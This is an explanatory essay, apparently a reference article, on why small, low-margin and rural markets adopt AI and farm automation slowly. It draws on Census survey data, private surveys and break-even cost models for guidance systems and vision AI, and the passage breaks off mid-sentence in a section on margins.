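# Why small, low-margin and rural markets are slow to adopt capable automation

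## What counts as adoption, and how large is the gap?

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people would otherwise do. Large firms tend to adopt new kinds early, while small firms, firms that earn little on each sale and rural users tend to follow years later, or never. Satellite-steered farm machinery, business software and broadband, on which much other technology depends, all spread this way. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes text on request, in November 2022, economists and statistical offices have been watching whether artificial intelligence (AI) follows the same pattern.

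Explanations of the delay fall into four groups. Some costs of adoption are fixed regardless of how much the technology is used, so they are proportionally largest for small users. Some users have too few records for the technology to learn from. Some distrust the technology or the company selling it. And where customers are few, there may be nobody nearby to install, repair or explain the technology. The remedy depends on the explanation, since a subsidy does little for a farmer who can afford a machine but cannot get it repaired.

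The length of the delay also matters, but published adoption figures differ widely. In the spring of 2026, one survey put AI adoption among small employers in the United States at 82 per cent. The government's survey found fewer than 20 per cent of the smallest firms using it.

### Terms

Adoption means that a firm, farm or person uses a technology at all in a stated period. A bakery whose owner asked a chatbot last week to word a job advertisement counts as an adopter, and so does a bank that screens every payment with AI. They differ in intensity of use, meaning how much of their work they do with the technology. Adoption can be high even when intensity is very low. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69 per cent of firms used AI and that the executives themselves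 used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology among its possible users over time. The adoption gap is the difference between two groups' adoption rates at the same date, and people often misread it as a measure of delay. Suppose that adoption among large firms goes from 10 per cent to 20, 40, 60 and 65 in successive years, and that small firms follow the same path exactly one year behind. The gap starts at 10 percentage points, doubles to 20, stays there for a year and then drops to 5. The gap can therefore widen in a technology's early years and narrow later even if the delay stays the same.

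Small, low-margin and rural are separate conditions. A two-partner patent practice in Boston is small, but it keeps a large share of every fee, and a month's software subscription may cost less than it bills for an hour's work. A national supermarket chain is large but keeps only a few cents of each dollar of sales. It can spread the cost of a stock-forecasting system over hundreds of shops, but it has little money to spare for one that fails. A 4,000-hectare grain farm in Montana may be large and profitable but have a weak signal and be three hours from the nearest mechanic. A village shop can meet all three conditions, so they are easy to confuse.

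### The Census Bureau's survey

The best measure of adoption among American firms is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. The bureau splits a sample of about 1.2 million businesses into six panels and surveys a different panel every two weeks, so each business is surveyed once every twelve weeks for a year. The survey covers employers outside farming with receipts of at least $1,000, and its main question on AI is about the previous two weeks.

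Most businesses that receive the survey do not answer it. Over the winter of 2025–26, when the bureau added a supplement of further questions on AI, about 117,000 businesses responded, a rate of around 10 per cent. A sample that large keeps chance error in the national figure small, but it does not correct for differences between the businesses that respond and those that don't. Owners who ignore official forms may also be less likely to have tried a chatbot, in which case the survey overstates adoption. It would understate adoption if growing firms use AI more than others but are too busy to respond. The direction of the net error is unknown.

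Because the bureau's survey omits farms, its agriculture category consists of forestry, fishing and businesses that serve farms. Readers of the industry tables can mistake its figures for figures about farms. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, for instance, uses the bureau's data to rank agriculture among the lagging industries. Separate statistics cover adoption on farms themselves, including precision agriculture (farming with satellite guidance, sensors and maps).

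The survey also leaves out self-employed people with no employees, which probably makes adoption among the smallest businesses look higher than it is. The Association for Enterprise Opportunity's *The Main Street AI Paradox*, a brief on American business owners with fewer than ten employees, found that solo operators and firms with little digital infrastructure were the least likely to adopt generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

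The bureau also changed its question on 17 November 2025, from whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" to whether it had used AI "in any of its business functions". A plumber who had a chatbot write an advertisement should have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, compared the answers before and after the change. Reported use rose by 7.5 percentage points, or 159 per cent, in manufacturing. It rose by 47 per cent in professional services, where producing the service and running the office are much the same activity. The two series therefore can't be joined, and any leap that a chart shows in American business adoption at the end of 2025 comes from the change of question.

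The question changed again on 19 October 2026, because an executive order obliged the bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reported that 13.9 per cent of businesses then said they did not know whether they used it. Allen put the share at about 10 or 11 per cent at the end of 2025. Nobody has established that the new name caused the rise. The safest recent figures for comparing businesses by size are those the bureau published on 22 October 2026, the last to use the earlier term.

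### Adoption by size of firm

The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* reports that overall AI use hovered between 17 and 20 per cent of firms from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026. Use was 37 per cent among firms with at least 250 employees, 32 per cent among those with 100 to 249, and below 20 per cent among those with four or fewer.

All of these rates had risen by the autumn. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's running chart of the bureau's data, has the national rate at 17.3 per cent in November 2025 and 24.6 per cent in the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, worked out averages of the six latest surveys for each size of firm:

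| Employees | Share of firms using AI, to early October 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

The adoption gap between the largest and smallest size classes is about 17 percentage points. Most of it is between firms with 100 or more employees and all smaller firms. Among firms with fewer than 50 employees, adoption hardly varies with size.

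The national adoption rate depends heavily on whether one counts firms or workers. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 18 per cent of firms used AI in a business function from November 2025 to January 2026. The employment-weighted rate, in which each firm counts in proportion to its number of workers, was 32 per cent. The rates differ because a small number of large firms employ most workers. According to Allen, firms with fewer than 50 workers make up 95 per cent of all firms and employ about 27 per cent of workers, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9 per cent of firms and employ 56 per cent. Applying those shares to the October rates in the table gives an average of about 23 per cent when every firm counts equally and about 34 per cent when every worker does. The firm-weighted rate is more useful for studying small markets, and the employment-weighted rate is probably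 more useful for forecasting national output.

The supplement also covered workers' own use of AI, whether or not the firm had formally adopted it. Workers used AI in their tasks in 23 per cent of firms, or 41 per cent when firms are weighted by employment. Both figures exceed the rates for formal use. In some firms, then, workers use AI that the firm has not formally adopted, while other firms use AI in some function even though none of their workers use it in their own tasks. The distinction is harder to draw in small firms. When the owner of a three-person garage asks a chatbot about a fault code, that could count as use by the firm or only by the owner.

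Most firms that have adopted AI use it narrowly. Of these adopters, 57 per cent use it in three or fewer business functions, most often in sales and marketing, and 65 per cent use it for three or fewer kinds of worker task. Writing and editing are by far the most common tasks. Production, distribution and sourcing, where manufacturers and hauliers do most of their work, are among the functions least likely to involve AI.

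The survey publishes no results by profitability, so sector is the only available proxy for margins. In early May 2026 about 14 per cent of retailers used AI, compared with 19.8 per cent of all firms and 39.7 per cent of firms in the information sector, which includes software and publishing. Retail margins are thin, so the low figure is consistent with the idea that thin margins slow adoption. But other explanations fit equally well, since most retailers are small and much of their work is physical. The figure also covers businesses as different as supermarket chains and gift shops.

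### Is the gap closing?

Two official sources, less than a year apart, seem to disagree about whether small firms are catching up with large ones in using AI. *New Advocacy Article Highlights Small Businesses Closing the AI Adoption Gap*, published in 2025, reported that they were. It came from the Office of Advocacy of the US Small Business Administration (SBA), which independently represents small firms within the government. Six months earlier, 6.3 per cent of small businesses had been using AI, against 11.1 per cent of large ones. The small-business rate had since reached 8.8 per cent, and the office judged that small firms might be about a year behind. In May 2026, the Census Bureau reported that AI use had risen since December among firms with at least 20 employees but had not changed significantly among smaller ones.

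The gap narrowed in 2025 partly because use among large firms fell. Willison's chart of the bureau's figures shows use among firms with 250 or more employees peaking at around 14 per cent in July 2025 and falling to about 12 per cent by the end of the summer. With small firms at 8.8 per cent, that left a gap of about 3 points, down from nearly 5. If large firms had stayed at their July level, the gap would have been slightly wider than it was at the start.

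The fall among large firms may not have been real. Allen reports about 20,000 responses per survey in late 2025, of which 2.2 per cent, or roughly 440, came from firms of this size. In a simple random sample of 440, a rate of 12 per cent has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. Averaging several surveys reduces that margin but doesn't remove it. The gain among small firms is more reliable because it is based on far more responses.

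The two readings also use different cutoffs between small and large firms. The SBA defines a small business as one with fewer than 250 employees, while the Census article counts a firm with 20 as large. Firms with 20 to 249 employees were therefore classed as small in 2025 and large in 2026, and they were among those still growing.

The stall among the smallest firms did not last. Their adoption rate climbed from below 20 per cent in the spring to above 23 per cent in the autumn. The national rate rose by more than seven points between November 2025 and October 2026, and nearly all of that rise must have come from firms with fewer than 50 workers. Larger firms make up only 5 per cent of all firms, so a ten-point rise in their adoption rate lifts the national rate by half a point.

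The gap between large and small firms has widened in percentage points but hardly changed as a ratio. Use among the largest firms rose from about 30 per cent in February 2026 to about 40 per cent in October, a gain of about ten points, or a third. The national rate, which small firms dominate, rose by fewer points but by about the same proportion. Measured as a delay, the gap was at least eight months, because in October the smallest firms had yet to reach the largest firms' February level. The SBA's estimate of a year looks reasonable, though perhaps a little low.

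Data covering longer periods are ambiguous in the same way. Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search site, found that AI adoption grew relatively faster among smaller firms than among larger ones between 2018 and 2025. At the end of that period, larger firms were still much more likely to have adopted AI, and 49.9 per cent of the largest 1 per cent had done so.

### Why the smallest firms sometimes report more than the next size up

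In the October table, firms with one to four employees have a higher adoption rate than those with five to nineteen. Bonney and colleagues call this pattern J-shaped because adoption dips slightly after the smallest firms, then rises with size. The dip does not appear in every snapshot. In *AI adoption by firm size*, Poleg found that use rose steadily with the number of employees in August 2026. A difference of one or two points in a survey of this kind is weak evidence on its own, but Allen, looking at the data for 2025, also judged adoption among the smallest firms stronger than their size would predict.

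Firm age is the best-supported explanation. New firms are usually small, and Allen reports higher use among younger firms, as do Yotzov and colleagues. A business founded in 2024 had no old system to replace and no established routines to change. Surveys for 2017 and 2018 found that AI use rose with firm size, but the Census Bureau's *Is AI Use Increasing Among Small Businesses?* (2024) noted that generative AI might disproportionately affect small firms.

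The mix of trades probably contributes. A firm of three people is more likely to be a consultancy or a design studio than a factory, and professional services are among the heaviest users. Who fills in the form may also matter. In a firm of three, it is likely to be the owner, who knows what everyone does, while the office manager in a firm of fifteen may not know that the estimator drafts quotes with a chatbot. Allen points out an effect in the opposite direction, which is that a firm with more employees is more likely to have at least one whose work justifies answering yes. Firms of five to nineteen may be too large for the owner's own habits to determine the answer and too small to employ anyone whose job is to bring in new software. The published tables do not break down the results by size and age together, so we can only guess how much each explanation contributes.

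### Why private surveys find four firms in five

Goldman Sachs' *AI Presents a Major Opportunity for Small Businesses* (2026) gives the share of small businesses currently using AI as 76 per cent. Bowling (2026), in *82% of Small Businesses Now Use AI*, recounts a survey by the SBE Council, a small-business advocacy group, with the result in the title. In the Connected Commerce Council's *New Study Reveals Small-Business Enthusiasm for AI* (2026) the figure is 70 per cent. The Goldman survey ran from 27 January to 4 February 2026, inside the very period for which the Census supplement found AI in 18 per cent of firms. (The bureau asked those questions from 17 November to 8 February, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026).)

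The samples account for some of it. Goldman's 1,256 respondents were all participants in 10,000 Small Businesses, the bank's training programme. Owners who give up working time for a course on growing their business are not typical, and they are plausibly the first to try a new tool. The SBE Council surveyed 517 employers with 2 to 99 workers.

The surveys' questions also differ. The SBE Council counted any employer that had adopted at least one AI tool, and its typical respondent used five. The Connected Commerce Council's 70 per cent is looser because it combines leaders who had "already invested in AI training and adoption" with those who only planned to, who would not ordinarily count as adopters. Goldman's survey also found that 14 per cent of small businesses were fully integrating AI into their core operations. This stricter figure measures intensity of use, and it received less attention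 than the 76 per cent.

Estimates of adoption also depend on who answers the survey. Allen compares the Census figure of 18 per cent with two others from November 2025. In a household survey, 41 per cent of the workforce said that they used generative AI at work. In a survey of business leaders by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, firms employing 78 per cent of the labour force had adopted AI. The figures differ mainly because the Atlanta survey weights firms by employment and the household survey samples people, most of whom work for larger employers. Allen adds that senior leaders may now feel some pressure to report AI use as proof of efficiency. Workers may also know of uses that their managers don't.

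Payment records avoid some of these problems. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* measures adoption by what firms buy, so faulty memory and a wish to look modern can't affect the result. But this method misses free tools, and a very small firm may use only the free version of a chatbot. The paper reports that falling costs had made AI much easier for small businesses to adopt, but that substantial adoption gaps persisted.

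The Census figure is the best of these counts of American businesses that use AI, because only its sample resembles the business population. It may well be too low as a count of firms where anyone has used AI at all. A survey from the euro area suggests how much the results can depend on the form of the question.

### The euro area

*Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, a European Central Bank paper by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, analyses interviews from December 2025 with 5,067 firms in 12 countries. Interviewers asked senior executives, mostly by telephone, to rate their firm's use of AI as no current use, very infrequent or experimental use, moderate use, or significant use.

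Around 70 per cent of firms reported some use. The share reporting none fell with size, from 41 per cent of micro firms (fewer than 10 employees) to 35 per cent of small firms, 25 per cent of medium-sized firms and 13 per cent of firms with more than 250 employees. The adoption gap between the largest firms and micro firms is 28 points, wider than the American gap. Adoption is also far higher than in America among both groups.

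Much of the apparent threefold gap in AI use between European and American micro firms seems to come from the response scale. About a third of euro-area firms chose "very infrequent use or use in pilot projects", and many of those might answer no if asked whether they had used AI in the past two weeks. Moderate and significant use together come to 38 per cent. Another reason to doubt the gap is that the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, which also questioned executives, found that about 70 per cent of firms used AI across four countries, including the United States.

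Some 7 to 8 per cent of firms in every size class, micro firms included, reported significant use, the highest level on the scale. Among European firms, then, size is related to whether a firm uses AI at all, but hardly to whether it uses AI heavily. Sector makes more difference, with 28 per cent of firms in information technology and research reporting significant use, against 4 per cent in construction. Firms founded around or after late 2022 also reported more intensive use, which agrees with the American evidence on age. However, executives rated their own firms, and "significant" may mean one subscription and a changed working day in a two-person studio, while it would have to mean much more in a carmaker.

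### Rural counties

None of these surveys isolates rural users. The most detailed American figures come from Microsoft, whose researchers estimated AI use for every county. *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven*, the company's own summary, gives a rate of 32.9 per cent of working-age people in metropolitan counties and 16.2 per cent in rural ones. Counties with mid-sized towns fall in between, at just under 22 per cent. A county counts as rural here only if it is outside any metropolitan area and its urban population is below 5,000.

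The measure is called AI User Share. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced it to compare countries, using anonymised usage data from Microsoft products. *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended it to counties. For counties, the measure is the share of active Microsoft users who used a major AI service, whether Microsoft's or a competitor's. Active users are those with at least 90 minutes of activity in a month, mostly on desktop and laptop computers. Internet addresses gave each user's approximate location.

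Many counties have too few such users for a stable figure, so the researchers fitted a statistical model. For each county i it estimates an underlying rate μ:

logit(μᵢ) = α + xᵢβ + sᵢ + uᵢ + εᵢ

The logit, the logarithm of the odds, keeps the estimated rate between 0 and 100 per cent. On the right, α is the national baseline, xᵢβ is the effect of the county's age structure and type (metropolitan, middling or rural), sᵢ is an effect shared by the whole state, uᵢ pulls the county's estimate towards those of its neighbours, and εᵢ is noise. The estimate stays close to what Microsoft observed where data are plentiful, but depends mostly on the other terms where data are scarce. For example, the estimate for Harding County, New Mexico, which has 635 inhabitants, comes almost entirely from its neighbours, its age structure and its rural classification. The researchers then replaced the results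 for 268 of the 3,143 counties with a simpler estimate, adjusted all the results for access to computers, phones and broadband, and scaled them to match the national rate.

The rural figure is therefore only partly observed. A thinly populated county receives a low estimate because other rural counties with older populations and better data had low readings. This is a sensible way to fill a gap, but the map can't be used to test whether being rural matters after accounting for age, because the model used both to produce the estimates. The checks don't settle the question either. When the researchers left out one state at a time and predicted its counties from the rest of the country, the predictions correlated at 0.88 with the full model's estimates. But they ran this check on 1,602 counties with more than 10,000 stable users each, which excludes the smallest rural counties, and they compared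 one set of model estimates with another because there was no independent county data.

Some of the 16.7-point difference between metropolitan and rural counties may come from differences in age, education and industry. Age clearly matters, since counties with a high share of residents aged 18 to 24 average 28.6 per cent, against 20.3 per cent elsewhere. That 8.3-point difference is half as large as the one between metropolitan and rural counties, but subtracting it would not show how much remains between places of similar age, because colleges cluster in metropolitan counties and the two differences overlap.

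The effect of education is harder to judge because the model contains no measure of schooling and the other evidence is indirect. Of the 15 counties with the highest use, 13 are in the top 5% for young adults, and colleges are common nearby. Students alone could explain this pattern, even if education had no effect on use among the working population.

In separate regressions that controlled for county type, age structure and household income, use was higher where more people worked in professional services, information, finance and health care, and lower where more worked in farming, mining, construction and manufacturing. Rural jobs are more often in the second group. Income probably matters too, though the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), which tracks use of the chatbot Claude, found that it explained less than half of the variation in use between states.

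Together, these differences in population and work probably account for a good part of the rural shortfall. Misra and colleagues publish no breakdown and warn against reading their associations as causes, so the evidence is consistent with a share as small as a third of the gap or with most of it.

The county figures also count people, whether at work or not, while the Census survey counts firms. A student in a college town who uses a chatbot for an essay raises the metropolitan rate, even if no local business has adopted the technology. There is no official American figure for rural firms to compare with the 16.2 per cent, because the Census Bureau publishes its survey results only by state, sector, firm size and the 25 largest metropolitan areas.

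## How do fixed costs set a minimum size for adoption, and does renting remove it?

A farmer with 200 acres and a farmer with 5,000 pay the same price for a satellite receiver and spend about as many evenings learning to use it, but the larger farm spreads these fixed costs across 25 times as much land. Fixed costs therefore create a break-even size, below which adoption loses money even if the technology works perfectly.

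### The break-even rule

Adoption pays when the yearly saving is greater than the yearly cost. The saving is the amount saved on each unit of work, s, multiplied by the number of units in a year, n. The cost consists of running fees, m, and a yearly share of the purchase price, F. If the technology lasts L years and money costs a rate of interest r, that yearly share equals the repayment on a loan of F over L years. A firm therefore gains by adopting when

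s × n > F × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ᴸ) + m

and its break-even size is the right-hand side divided by s.

Suppose a guidance system, which steers a tractor by satellite so that its passes do not overlap, costs $15,000 and lasts five years. At 8 per cent interest, that is equivalent to $3,757 a year, and a $1,000 annual subscription to the positioning signal brings the total to $4,757. If the system saves $6 an acre each year in seed, fuel and chemicals, a farm needs about 793 acres (320 hectares) to break even. A 2,000-acre farm would gain $7,243 a year, and a 200-acre farm would lose $3,557.

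Cheaper equipment lowers the break-even acreage, but subscription fees still set a minimum. At $7,500 the same system would break even at 480 acres. If the supplier gave it away, the farmer would still need 167 acres to cover the subscription. Steering equipment has become cheaper on roughly this scale. In *How Small Farms Benefit From Big Tech*, Miller quotes a manager at the machinery maker New Holland who put the older hydraulic systems at $8,000 to $13,000 and the newer electric ones at $3,000 to $7,500.

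On real farms, the saving per acre also varies with the fields. In *Economics of Precision Agricultural Technologies Across the Great Plains*, Smith, Dhuyvetter and colleagues used measurements of 553 fields in Colorado, Kansas and Nebraska to estimate the return on two additions to a crop sprayer: satellite guidance and automatic section control, which shuts off parts of the spraying boom over ground already covered. Buying both was profitable in every district once the sprayer covered 3,500 acres a year. Farmers there spray most land two or three times a season, so a farm of 1,167 to 1,750 acres was large enough anywhere in the region.

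Farms in two parts of Kansas needed very different acreages to earn the same return on section control, so a single national threshold would be wrong for both. In east-central Kansas, where fields are small and irregular, a 1,111-acre farm that sprayed three times a year earned a 31.6 per cent return on the equipment. In west-central Kansas, a farm needed about 2,600 acres to earn the same return, because the fields are larger and squarer and section control has less wasted spray to prevent. Small fields raise the saving per acre, but a small farm has fewer acres over which to spread the cost.

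### The reaper

Economic historians have argued about this rule for sixty years using the case of the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine that cut grain much faster than people could by hand. American farmers bought few reapers in the two decades after the machine's invention in the 1830s. In 1966 Paul David, an economist at Stanford, proposed that until the mid-1850s most farms were too small for a reaper to be worth buying.

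According to the Richmond Fed's account of David's argument, two changes then made the reaper worth buying on more farms. The average farm grew as grain production moved from the East to the flat, fertile Midwest. More importantly, the threshold fell. Railway building drew labour away from the fields, so wages rose relative to the price of a reaper and each acre cut by machine saved more money. David put the threshold at 21 acres above the average farm's grain acreage in 1849–53, but only 5 acres above it in the following four years. Many farms are larger than average, so a good number would have exceeded a threshold that close to the average. That could explain why sales rose sharply when they did.

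In the 1970s, Alan Olmstead, an economist at the University of California, Davis, objected to David's assumption that the reaper had hardly improved, and above all to his assumption that each farm had to buy its own. Farmers shared reapers with neighbours or hired them, so the size of an individual farm did not determine whether a reaper was profitable.

Later evidence on who bought the machines supported him. In *Beyond the Threshold*, Olmstead and Rhode (1995) found a surprisingly large number of small-scale farmers among the early buyers. Cooperative exchanges between farms and local markets in reaping had encouraged the machine's spread. Buying a reaper was not necessarily a mistake for a small farmer, since cutting the neighbours' grain could help pay for it.

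Farms can also share a guidance system, because the 793-acre minimum applies to the machine and several farms can meet it together. Four 200-acre farms have 800 acres between them, and each pays $1,189 a year and saves $1,200. Each farm gains only $11 a year, which is less than the value of an hour spent scheduling the shared system.

A farm can also cross the threshold by growing. *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture*, Olmstead and Rhode's statistical analysis of the switch from horses to tractors, found that larger farms were more likely to adopt tractors and that adopting tractors in turn made farms larger. Some small farms that would never have bought a tractor were absorbed by neighbouring farms that had one. This raises the adoption rate, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that small farmers adopted tractors.

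### Custom hire

Custom hire goes further than sharing, because a contractor brings the machine and does the job. The farmer pays by the acre and has no machine to finance or maintain. Whether hiring or owning is cheaper depends on the acreage. Suppose a sprayer costs $24,000 a year to own and $2 an acre to run, and a contractor charges $5 an acre. Owning saves $3 an acre before the fixed cost, so it is cheaper only above 8,000 acres of spraying a year. Langemeier (2017) made this comparison for a case farm in Indiana and pointed out that hiring also saves the farmer time in the field.

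A farmer below the threshold can still buy the machine and use it on other people's land for a fee. Iowa State University Extension publishes a worksheet for calculating how many acres of other people's land the owner of a combine or sprayer must cover to break even. A farmer with 500 acres who bought the guidance system above would be $1,757 a year short. At $4 an acre, that farmer would have to cover 439 acres of neighbours' land to make up the difference, before counting fuel and time.

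*Precision Agriculture Equipment Ownership versus Custom Hire* (Gandonou, Dillon and colleagues, 2006) calculated the cropped area at which buying precision equipment beats hiring it, and concluded that commercial grain farmers in Kentucky would buy. That result is compatible with Olmstead's, because large farms own the equipment while small farms still use it by hiring.

Small farms that hire contractors may even get better equipment than medium-sized farms that own theirs. Terry Griffin, an economist at Kansas State University whom Miller interviewed, said that contractors' machines tend to be less than three years old and carry the newest technology. A small farm that hires a contractor may therefore get more yield data than a medium-sized farm with an older combine. Farms large enough to own machinery but too small to replace it often may have the weakest access to new technology.

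Renting does not make small users as cheap to serve as large ones. Sprayers lose time turning in small, irregular fields, and contractors charge for it. Smith and colleagues cite an average charge in 2009 of $5.60 an acre in east-central Kansas, 21 per cent more than the $4.61 in the west-central district. Their own estimates, based on the time a sprayer would need in each district, were $6.03 and $4.46.

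Scheduling is the harder problem, because neighbours tend to need the machine in the same week. Suppose the four 200-acre farms can sow 80 acres a day with their shared equipment. The first finishes in two and a half days, and the last waits seven and a half days to start. Sharing gains the four farms only $43 a year in total. The average wait is nearly four days, so a loss of a cent and a half per acre for each day of delay would cancel that gain.

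How much this matters depends on the job. A farmer without the guidance kit can sow by eye and give up $6 an acre, although if one of the four does so, the remaining 600 acres no longer cover the kit's cost. A farmer without a combine when the wheat is ripe may lose part of the crop. Contractors reduce the problem by travelling. Harvest crews on the Great Plains follow the ripening wheat north from Texas, so one combine can work through several harvests in a summer. But within a single district the wheat ripens at the same time, so some farmers still have to wait.

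Contractors must also find enough work within driving distance to cover their own fixed costs. An extension adviser at the University of Idaho told Ag Proud, a farming magazine, that the "big first question" for a producer is whether custom hire is available. Remoteness can prevent a farm from renting even when small size alone would not. A 200-acre farm among many similar farms can probably hire a contractor, but an identical farm at the end of a long valley may find nobody willing to make the trip, just as it may struggle to get a technician.

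### AI built for a single firm

Renting should work better for AI than it did for reapers, because farmers needed reapers during the same harvest week, while one AI system can serve a thousand firms at once. How much renting helps depends on how much of the system's cost those firms can share.

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies the break-even rule to computer vision, AI that interprets images. Its opening example is a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6 per cent of their time checking ingredients by eye. A camera and a trained system could in principle do the checking, but the task is worth only $14,400 a year to the bakery, far less than such a system would cost.

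They then made the same comparison for 414 visual tasks across American businesses outside farming. They asked people who knew each job how accurate a worker had to be, then estimated the cost of a system that accurate. The estimate covered engineers' time, training images, computing and regular retraining over a five-year life. If each firm built its own systems, automation was cheaper than labour for tasks that made up only 23 per cent of the total pay for this work.

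Size matters even among large companies. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary by some of the same researchers, reports that a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work. Even a firm with over a million employees would find the last 15 per cent too expensive to automate. Costs also have to fall exponentially for the share worth automating to rise linearly, so cheaper technology helps more slowly than one might expect.

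Svanberg and colleagues gave each firm a yes-or-no choice between a worker and a system just as capable. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, a later paper by an overlapping team, let the firm decide how accurate a system to build. A less accurate one is cheaper but leaves more for people to do. In their model the firm chooses the accuracy, a, that gives the largest value of

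δ × r(a) × W − κ(a, Y)

and builds nothing if no accuracy gives a value above zero. W is the cost of having workers do the whole task, δ is the visual part of it, and r(a) is the proportion of the visual part that the system takes over. The last term, κ, is the cost of building a system of that accuracy and using it for Y decisions. This is the break-even rule again, except that the saving and the fixed cost both now depend on a choice.

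Li and colleagues estimate r(a) by measuring a task's uncertainty as entropy, a quantity from information theory. A biologist identifying which of 500 equally likely species is in a photograph starts with an entropy of 6.2, the natural logarithm of 500. Biologists make some mistakes, so a little uncertainty remains after they answer, say 0.2. A vision system that reduces the uncertainty from 6.2 to 1.7 has done 4.5 of the 6.0 units of work, or 75 per cent, and the biologist does the rest. If the system reaches 0.2 unaided, the visual work is fully automated.

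This calculation assumes that working time falls in proportion to uncertainty. Psychologists have found such a relationship for reaction times in simple choices, and related patterns in reading. The relationship is less certain for a whole working day. Someone given a shortlist of three species still has to open the photograph and look at it, which may take nearly as long as it would without the shortlist.

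To estimate the cost of accuracy, Li and colleagues further trained an existing image-recognition model under 80 combinations of settings, varying the number of categories, the number of images per category and the size of the model, and fitted a curve to the results. For a simple choice between two categories, a small system replaces about 80 per cent of the visual labour and a medium-sized one 91 per cent, but the medium-sized system needs four times as many images, five times as many training steps and a model 20 times larger. With 500 categories, the same expansion raises the share from 35 to 75 per cent. A firm often does best to stop short of full automation and keep people for the remaining work.

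The largest obstacle for a small firm is the cost of engineering, which comes before any of this. Li and colleagues estimate it at $2.14 million up front and $295,000 a year for maintenance, equivalent to $3.49 million over five years at a 5 per cent discount rate. This excludes images and computing. In their model, the firm collects fresh images and retrains the system six times a year, and eight people label each image to make the labels reliable.

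On these assumptions, 10.8 per cent of the pay for visual tasks is worth automating when each firm builds its own system. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 points of that and full automation for 2.4. More than 99.99 per cent of firms would build nothing, and the savings come from a few very large employers. The total is less than half of Svanberg and colleagues' 23 per cent, even though firms in the newer model can also choose a cheaper, less accurate system. Different estimates of cost and accuracy probably explain most of the difference, so both percentages are rough.

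The engineering figure is the weakest part of the calculation. It comes from one IBM project that built a forecasting system and did not involve images. Li and colleagues raised its costs by 21.5 per cent to reflect the growth of technical salaries since 2018, but kept the amount of work the same. AI systems now write a good deal of code, so such a project probably takes fewer hours.

A small bakery should not commission its own vision system, even if the estimated engineering cost is ten times too high. Each baker's ingredient checks are worth $2,880 a year, while the $3.49 million engineering cost is equivalent to about $805,000 a year over five years. A bakery would need about 280 bakers to cover the engineering alone, and would still need 28 if that cost fell by 90%.

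### AI as a service

Far more work is worth automating when firms share a system. Li and colleagues find that 96.7 per cent of the pay for visual tasks is worth automating if one system serves every firm in a narrowly defined industry, and 99.6 per cent if one serves the whole economy. Sharing had a smaller effect in Svanberg and colleagues' earlier model, where up to 88 per cent was worth automating when suppliers served whole industries. Visual tasks are a small part of most jobs, so even 99.6 per cent of the pay for them is less than 4 per cent of all American pay.

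Sharing also changes which kind of automation is best. Partial automation dominates in Li and colleagues' firm-by-firm results, and they present it as often the cheapest outcome in the long run. Under economy-wide sharing, however, full automation accounts for 95.8 of the 99.6 per cent. In this model, partial automation is largely a result of small scale, because nearly full accuracy is worth paying for once many customers share the cost.

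These shared figures are upper limits. They are based on the assumption that firms in an industry do the task the same way, so that one system suits them all. They also compare the total saving with the total cost, leaving out the supplier's profit. A supplier with no rivals could charge a bakery nearly as much as the system saved it. The Brookings article predicts that a few platforms will accumulate most of the data and customers, and warns that some may become natural monopolies.

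The model also leaves out what each customer must spend separately. If k firms share a system that costs F a year, each one's rule becomes

s × n > F / k + g

where g is the yearly cost of putting the system to work in that particular firm. For the bakery it would include the camera, its installation, the owner's time and someone to deal with false alarms. As the number of customers grows, F / k shrinks towards nothing, but g stays the same. If g is $3,000 a year, a bakery with one baker loses money on even a free system, while a bakery with two gains. Renting replaces a threshold of 280 bakers with a threshold of two. For most bakeries that is as good as removing it, but the smallest remain below it, and g will be higher for tasks that need more adjustment to the individual firm.

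The fixed cost g is unusually low for general-purpose chatbots. A subscription at $20 a month costs $240 a year, which an owner who values time at $40 an hour recovers by saving six hours. In the Census Bureau's figures for autumn 2026, adoption hardly varied with size among firms with fewer than 50 employees, as one would expect if the fixed cost were too small to matter. Adoption was also above 20 per cent, thousands of times the share of firms that Li and colleagues expect to build their own vision system, so most small adopters must be using something that another company built.

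Li and colleagues observe that suppliers sell general language models by use, but that AI services designed for particular industries are mostly not yet available. A small firm can therefore rent help with writing a letter more easily than help with inspecting its products. Even a service that passes the break-even test can find few customers among small firms.

### Low margins

Low margins cause a different problem from small size, and that problem depends on what the technology does. Suppose a tool costs $12,000 a year and raises sales of $1 million by 5 per cent, or $50,000. A firm with a contribution margin of 60 per cent keeps 60 cents of each extra dollar after the costs that rise with sales, so it gains $30,000, more than the tool costs. A firm with a margin of 20 per cent gains $10,000, which doesn't cover the cost. The tool is worth buying only if the firm's margin is above 24 per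 cent.

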